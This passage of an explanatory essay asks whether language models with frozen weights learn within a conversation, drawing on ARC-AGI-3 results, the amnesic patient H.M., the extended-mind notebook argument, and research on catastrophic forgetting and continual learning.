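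There is also reason to doubt how much of the learning happened during the game. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public and may have trained it on similar puzzles. On a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it had on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, so it had not learned them by playing that game. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than the older model.

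People bring knowledge to the games too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* reports that both people and models guess some rules early by comparing the game with familiar things. It proposes using worlds where common sense gives the wrong answer, so that a player has to find the real rules by acting. The present games also follow fixed rules and have definite endings, and ARC Prize does not claim that mastering them amounts to general intelligence. But they show that a frozen model can acquire a skill efficiently within a session, which is what matters by Chollet's standard. The test does not measure whether the player retains the skill a week later.

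### The patient who kept the skill

The patient known as H.M. could keep what he learned from one practice session to the next, which the frozen model can't do. In 1953 a surgeon treating his epilepsy removed much of the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, along with nearby tissue, and H.M. could no longer form lasting memories of events. In 1962 the psychologist Brenda Milner reported that he had nevertheless learned to trace the outline of a star while seeing his hand and the paper only in a mirror, which makes most people push the pencil the wrong way at first. He made fewer and fewer mistakes over three days and kept his improvement from each day to the next, although each day he had no memory of having practised.

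The amnesic patient H.M. kept skills he had practised but forgot the practice itself. A language model with fixed weights that plays the number game can refer back to the whole game, including the answer that ruled out even numbers, but it keeps no skill once the conversation is gone. H.M.'s memory of recent events was a little like the model's access to the conversation, in that it was temporary. He once remembered the number 584 for about a quarter of an hour by working out sums with its digits, but soon afterwards he had forgotten both the number and the sums.

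H.M.'s progress at mirror drawing is a good reason to deny that learning requires awareness of having learned. He improved through practice, and the improvement lasted for days without his needing to remember the practice or the improvement. The model shows that a system can recount and use its experience without acquiring any lasting skill. It doesn't show that awareness is enough for learning, because its ability to list the trials is weak evidence that it is aware of anything.

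A definition that requires lasting change counts H.M. as a learner and leaves it doubtful whether the model is one. This report's broad definition requires lasting change too, but doesn't specify how long an improvement must last. A student who crams a list of dates for an exam and forgets them within days still learned them, and a conversation can stay open for longer than that. So it seems arbitrary to deny that anything was learned in the conversation. It is more accurate to say that the model together with its conversation learned something, though the weights did not.

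Saved notes make the improvement last. In "The Extended Mind" (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and looks up a museum's address in a notebook he always carries. They argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, and that he therefore believes the museum is at that address even before he looks. A file that an assistant reads automatically at the start of every conversation plays a similar role. If Maria's correction is in that file, the assistant will get her dates right on Tuesday.

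Notes can also pass from one model to another. The software company Agno claims, in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set*, that Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 96.42 on the public games with the help of manuals that GPT-5.6 had written. Agno ran the test itself, and the public games are the easier ones. Gemini learned from instructions what GPT-5.6 had found out by playing, but neither model needed new weights for that knowledge to be kept and passed on.

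H.M.'s case also shows that some skills are hard to capture in notes. A note that the mirror reverses up and down would have helped him very little, because the skill lay in how his hand responded. Javed gave a similar example of people who lose the internal sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but some learn to over two or three years by watching their feet. Models can get further with notes than people can, because they act largely through text and can save a working program as well as advice. But a model that had to learn a new way of hearing or moving would probably need to change its weights.

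### Why engineers freeze the weights

Engineers could let a model adjust its weights after every conversation, but a naive update can destroy abilities the model already has. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*, and it can happen even in a network with two weights. Suppose the network multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. With both weights at 1, it gives the right answer, 2, for the inputs (1, 1). A new example requires the answer 3 for the inputs (1, 0). Since the second input is 0, only the first weight affects the error, and an update that fully corrects the error raises that weight to 3. The network then gives 4 for the old example. Weights of 3 and −1 would fit both examples, but the network would have had to train on both together to find them.

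Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, avoids the problem by training on large batches. As Javed understands it, the company collects data from many users and then makes a single update to its autocomplete model. He accepts this as continual learning but calls it inefficient, because one user can't teach the model something for herself alone. Maria's preference about dates, for example, would compete with everyone else's.

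Researchers have tried more selective updates. In 2025 Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues trained a language model to write its own study material from a new passage and then adjust its weights using that material. Without the passage in view, the model answered 47 per cent of questions about it correctly, compared with about 33 per cent after training on the passage alone. But after a series of such updates it began to forget the earlier passages. The same year, Jessy Lin and colleagues used a model with a large bank of memory slots and updated only the slots that the model used unusually heavily when processing the new facts. Its performance on an older set of questions fell by 11 per cent, compared with 89 per cent when they updated all the weights.

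Other systems change their weights for one task at a time. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an analysis of the competition on earlier ARC puzzles, some competitive entries were networks with only 7 million weights and no pretraining, which repeatedly adjusted their weights to fit each puzzle. A language model can reason about the same puzzle in text while its weights stay fixed. It would be odd to call only one of these learning, since both use the puzzle's examples to find a rule they didn't have before.

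Sutton thinks catastrophic forgetting can be entirely prevented. He wants the system to learn a separate step size for every weight, so that a new example changes a few weights a lot and most of them very little. He would combine this with *continual backprop*, which he and his colleagues published in 2024. Ordinary networks start with random weights and gradually lose the variety that made them good at learning, so the method keeps resetting a few little-used units to new random values. Javed doubts that engineers could just apply these methods to existing models, because the network has to learn how to learn from the start. He also expects the first results to be worse than those of current systems, which makes the approach hard to test against its rivals until someone has built it at full size.
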